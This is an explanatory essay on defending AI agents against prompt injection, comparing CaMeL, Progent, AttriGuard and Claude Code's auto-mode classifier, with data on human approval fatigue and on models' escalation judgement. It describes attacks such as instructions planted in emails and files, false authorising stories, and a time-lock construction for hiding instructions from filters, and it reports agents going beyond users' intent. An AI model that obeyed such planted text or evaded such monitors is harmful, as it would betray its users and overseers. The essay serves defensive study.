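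Suppose the owner tells the office assistant to pay today's invoice from the cleaning firm. The plan is to find the email, extract the amount and pay the account on file. If the email also contains an instruction to share the salary folder, the assistant won't share it, because the model that reads the email can't add a step to the plan. An attacker could still change the amount, but the amount has a tag showing that it came from an email, so a strict policy would hold the payment until the owner confirms it. These protections don't depend on anyone recognising the attack, so they work equally well against new wordings and techniques.

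In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a guarantee called noninterference for a small programming language for writing agents, and a computer has checked the proof. Under this guarantee, an attacker who controls the untrusted data cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results, though the guarantee does not cover what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found ways for information to get past its tags. For example, CaMeL tags a variable when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, although both outcomes reveal something about the secret.

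The proof covers every possible email, including those nobody foresaw, so it is sometimes possible to prove rules complete. However, it shows only that the agent complies with a written policy about data. It can't show that the policy includes everything the owner would want to hear about, and it assumes that the developer has labelled each source correctly. If the company labels its staff directory as trusted, the forged entry for a new colleague counts as trusted too. Nobody can prove that the rules cover everything their purpose requires unless someone has written that purpose down in full.

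### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions like CaMeL's make some legitimate tasks impossible, but estimates of how many vary widely. CaMeL's designers reported a fairly small loss, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Others have since measured larger ones:

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without the restrictions | Tasks completed with them |
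|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's designers, o3, under attack | 84% | 77% |
| Sharma and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking tasks | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, banking tasks | 70.8% | 37.5% |

Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with its policy checks on and off, but their percentages are rough because they used only 16 tasks with three runs each. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of about 20% and roughly five times the usual token use. No attack succeeded in its standard tests.

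*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the restrictions will reduce performance less as models get better at planning and writing code. The results from Sharma and colleagues don't yet support this, since the restrictions lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points for the larger Sonnet 5 and only 4.1 for the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is only one comparison, and better planning may still help with other tasks.

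Tight restrictions don't always reduce task completion this much. Progent, another of the five defences, writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and updates it as results come in. With Sonnet 5 making its decisions, its leak rate was about 10%, close to CaMeL's 9%, and it didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. Progent refused 22.7% of the calls that tasks were entitled to make, compared with 41.5% for CaMeL.

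### Harm inside permitted actions

Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, which completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent is allowed to explicitly mark certain untrusted data as acceptable for a sensitive action. Removing that option stops the attack but also makes the task impossible. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind.

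Garby and colleagues call such cases the semantic limit of these defences. Software can establish that a payment instruction came from a file, but not whether the file is trustworthy. An office assistant routinely faces this problem, because paying invoices means acting on documents that outsiders wrote. Garby and colleagues exclude from their own defence any task that lets untrusted content fully determine an action, such as "complete the to-do list in this file".

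Limits on actions also do little about harmful text. If an attacker gets the assistant to leave a contract deadline out of its summary, every tool call can still look normal. Narisetty and colleagues list this among the problems that would remain even if every action-level defence worked perfectly. Another problem they list is that a user may paste an attacker's text into a request, where it counts as trusted.

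Their own experiment, from June 2026, tested whether one of these defences, Progent, holds up against attackers who adapt to it, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the model that writes Progent's permissions did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues had broken most of the 12 defences they tested more than 90% of the time.

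This is encouraging, but Narisetty and colleagues, who build security tools themselves, warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. They tried only one adaptive attack, and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. They did not test attacks limited to permitted actions. Progent also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

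### The person who has to approve

CaMeL's policies and default-deny rules both send many decisions to a person. The rules may then have few gaps, but how well they protect depends on how carefully that person reviews each decision.

Most of the data on this come from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to manual approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before running most commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a classifier model decides instead by sorting actions into safe and dangerous. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

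A more informative experiment used 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People also added little to the classifier. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. If a command had needed approval from both, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. So adding a human check after an automated one may help less than you would expect from the success rate of each check on its own.

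The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. People also pay more attention to some questions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Asking a few questions about whole plans may therefore protect a company better than asking about every step.

These rates can make a complete set of rules worse than one with gaps. Suppose narrow rules cover half of all dangerous requests and send the office manager ten questions a day. Default-deny covers all dangerous requests but sends several hundred questions a day, so most come after the fiftieth. If the manager caught dangerous requests at the same rates as the testers, the narrow rules would stop about 8.5% of them and default-deny would stop slightly more than 5%.

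People also widen an agent's permissions to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. So a default-deny rule can lose much of its protection without anyone deciding to abandon it.

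### A classifier in the person's place

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) says the classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project. For most other actions, a fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower step uses reasoning to review whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second step raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

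With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases are hard, though, because the agent was trying to help and its actions looked reasonable. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

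In an outside measurement by Sharma and colleagues, auto mode leaked about 30%, the most of the five defences. It would have allowed 74 of 581 attacks, compared with 16 of 609 for CaMeL, but it reduced task completion by only 3.4 percentage points. The researchers had to put each test call into the agent's system prompt to make the agent propose it, which may have made some calls look authorised.

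Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The test provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When judgement works better than a rule

Someone who understands a rule's purpose can apply that purpose to cases the rule doesn't mention. A good office manager would hesitate to share the salary folder even if the written rules covered only payments, deletions and messages. A language model can also use this kind of judgement, which can prevent harm even though the gap in the rules remains.

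Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied both kinds of escalation at Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. In a randomised experiment with 647 customer-service workers, some supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries. An algorithm passed a chat to the worker if it detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities or signs of frustration in the customer. Workers could also step in whenever they chose. The table compares 11,069 chats that the agent started with similar chats that people handled from the beginning:

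| Who or what triggered the handover | Length of chat | Repeat contacts within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, technical problem | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm, customer frustration | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | +9.5% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No handover | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers' decisions led to much better results than the frustration rule, but the technical rule preserved ratings better than either. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing. The frustration rule relied on a signal that usually appeared late in the chat, when the customer was already annoyed, and workers then put less effort into these chats. An earlier signal might have made the rule as useful as the technical one, so the result doesn't show that judgement is generally better than rules.

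The experiment randomly assigned workers to supervise the agent, but not chats to types of handover, so workers may have chosen chats that were easier to rescue. The evidence that repeat contacts fell after their interventions is also weak (p < 0.1).

### Models' judgement

When the agent itself decides whether to hand over a decision, the outcome depends heavily on which model the company uses. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models would hand over half its decisions. The estimates ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which would hand over more than half of their decisions even when they were certain to be right. In the earlier example, where a check costs 5 dollars and a mistake costs 100, the right threshold is 95%. A model with a threshold of 53% would skip the 5-dollar check even when the expected loss was as high as 47 dollars.

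Instructions can improve a model's escalation decisions. When researchers told GPT-5-mini how serious mistakes were and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. However, they also gave it an estimate of its accuracy in each case, which nobody can supply for an unforeseen situation.

Models can also judge permission well when the evidence is clear. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when the same action is allowed and when it is forbidden, such as a refund before and after a manager withdraws an employee's authority to issue it. Two of eight configurations judged all 160 cases correctly. Another configuration allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions.

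Requiring a second model to agree with each approval can be expensive. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, the best model wrongly approved only one. A second model would have caught this mistake but also rejected 171 legitimate requests. If a person checked each of those rejections for 5 dollars, preventing one wrong approval would cost 855 dollars.

These tests supplied honest evidence, but an attacker can supply false evidence. Suppose the email asking for the salary folder adds that the owner hired the bookkeeper last week and has already agreed to the request. A rule that requires approval for all outside sharing would still apply, but the story may convince a model that weighs the circumstances, just as it may convince a person. Judgement can handle unlisted cases because it responds to the circumstances, so an attacker can influence it by lying about them.

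One defence is to hide the attacker's text from whoever judges the agent's actions. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. If the owner only asked for a summary of the day's email, an agent's proposal to share the salary folder would look unauthorised whatever the email said. But the classifier also misses honest evidence, such as whether the agent looked up the name of a job it wants to cancel or made it up.

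### A theorem about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, offer what may look like a proof that no outside check can succeed. They consider a filter that reads prompts before they reach a language model, and they make three main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough that many different texts would seem normal.
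- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel.

In one such puzzle, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. If t is a billion, the solver has to do a billion squarings in sequence. Someone who knows the two prime factors of n can take a shortcut that needs only a few thousand multiplications for a typical 2,048-bit n.

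In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in text that looks innocent. A program that generates text makes random choices between possible words, and an encrypted message can stand in for the random numbers behind those choices. The key to the message is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle, read the message and follow it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the text from an innocent prompt. Under these assumptions, there is a model that no such filter can protect.

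Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every model has this weakness. It also gives no estimate of how often real filters fail, and it doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

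A companion theorem covers filters that check a model's output. Even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail if harm is hard to recognise, though Ball and colleagues note that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Software that blocks every attempt to share a folder with an outsider works without interpreting the message that prompted the attempt, so neither theorem rules out limits on actions. The theorems do show a risk in relying on a low-compute classifier alone, especially if nobody outside the developer can inspect the model.

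Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so safety has to come partly from inside the model. That is a reasonable interpretation of the theorems, but it goes beyond what they prove.

### Whether repairs run out

Classifiers and models need repairs too, and a repair can open new gaps. In a two-week project, the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, so the repair worked beyond the known examples. But it also missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

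Suppose every later round had the same effect. If m is the miss rate before a round, the rate afterwards would be

0.5 × m + 0.02 × (1 − m)

Starting from 12%, it would fall to 7.8%, 5.7% and 4.7%, then level off at about 3.8%, where each round would open as many gaps as it closed. Two weeks of work can't establish such a pattern. A company can also avoid part of the problem by rerunning old attacks after every change. Jing and colleagues recommend comparing results case by case like this, because totals can hide the cases that got worse. In most of their runs, changing the format of a model's answers led it to approve some legitimate requests it had previously failed to approve, but to stop approving others.

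The premise that repairs take time has exceptions. A company can prepare for an announced change, and OpenAI's automated search finds some attacks before outsiders do. But when nobody foresees a change, the delay in repairing the rules still limits how small the share of cases they miss can get.

Of the three claims about permanence, the claim that new gaps will keep appearing therefore holds up best for an agent like the office assistant, which has broad duties, works in changing surroundings and has to act on what outsiders write. The gaps could still be rare. Suppose that each week, new types of situation that need a person but have no rule make up another 0.01% of the assistant's traffic, and that the company writes a rule for each type within a week. At 100 episodes a day, the assistant would meet such a gap about once every 14 weeks.
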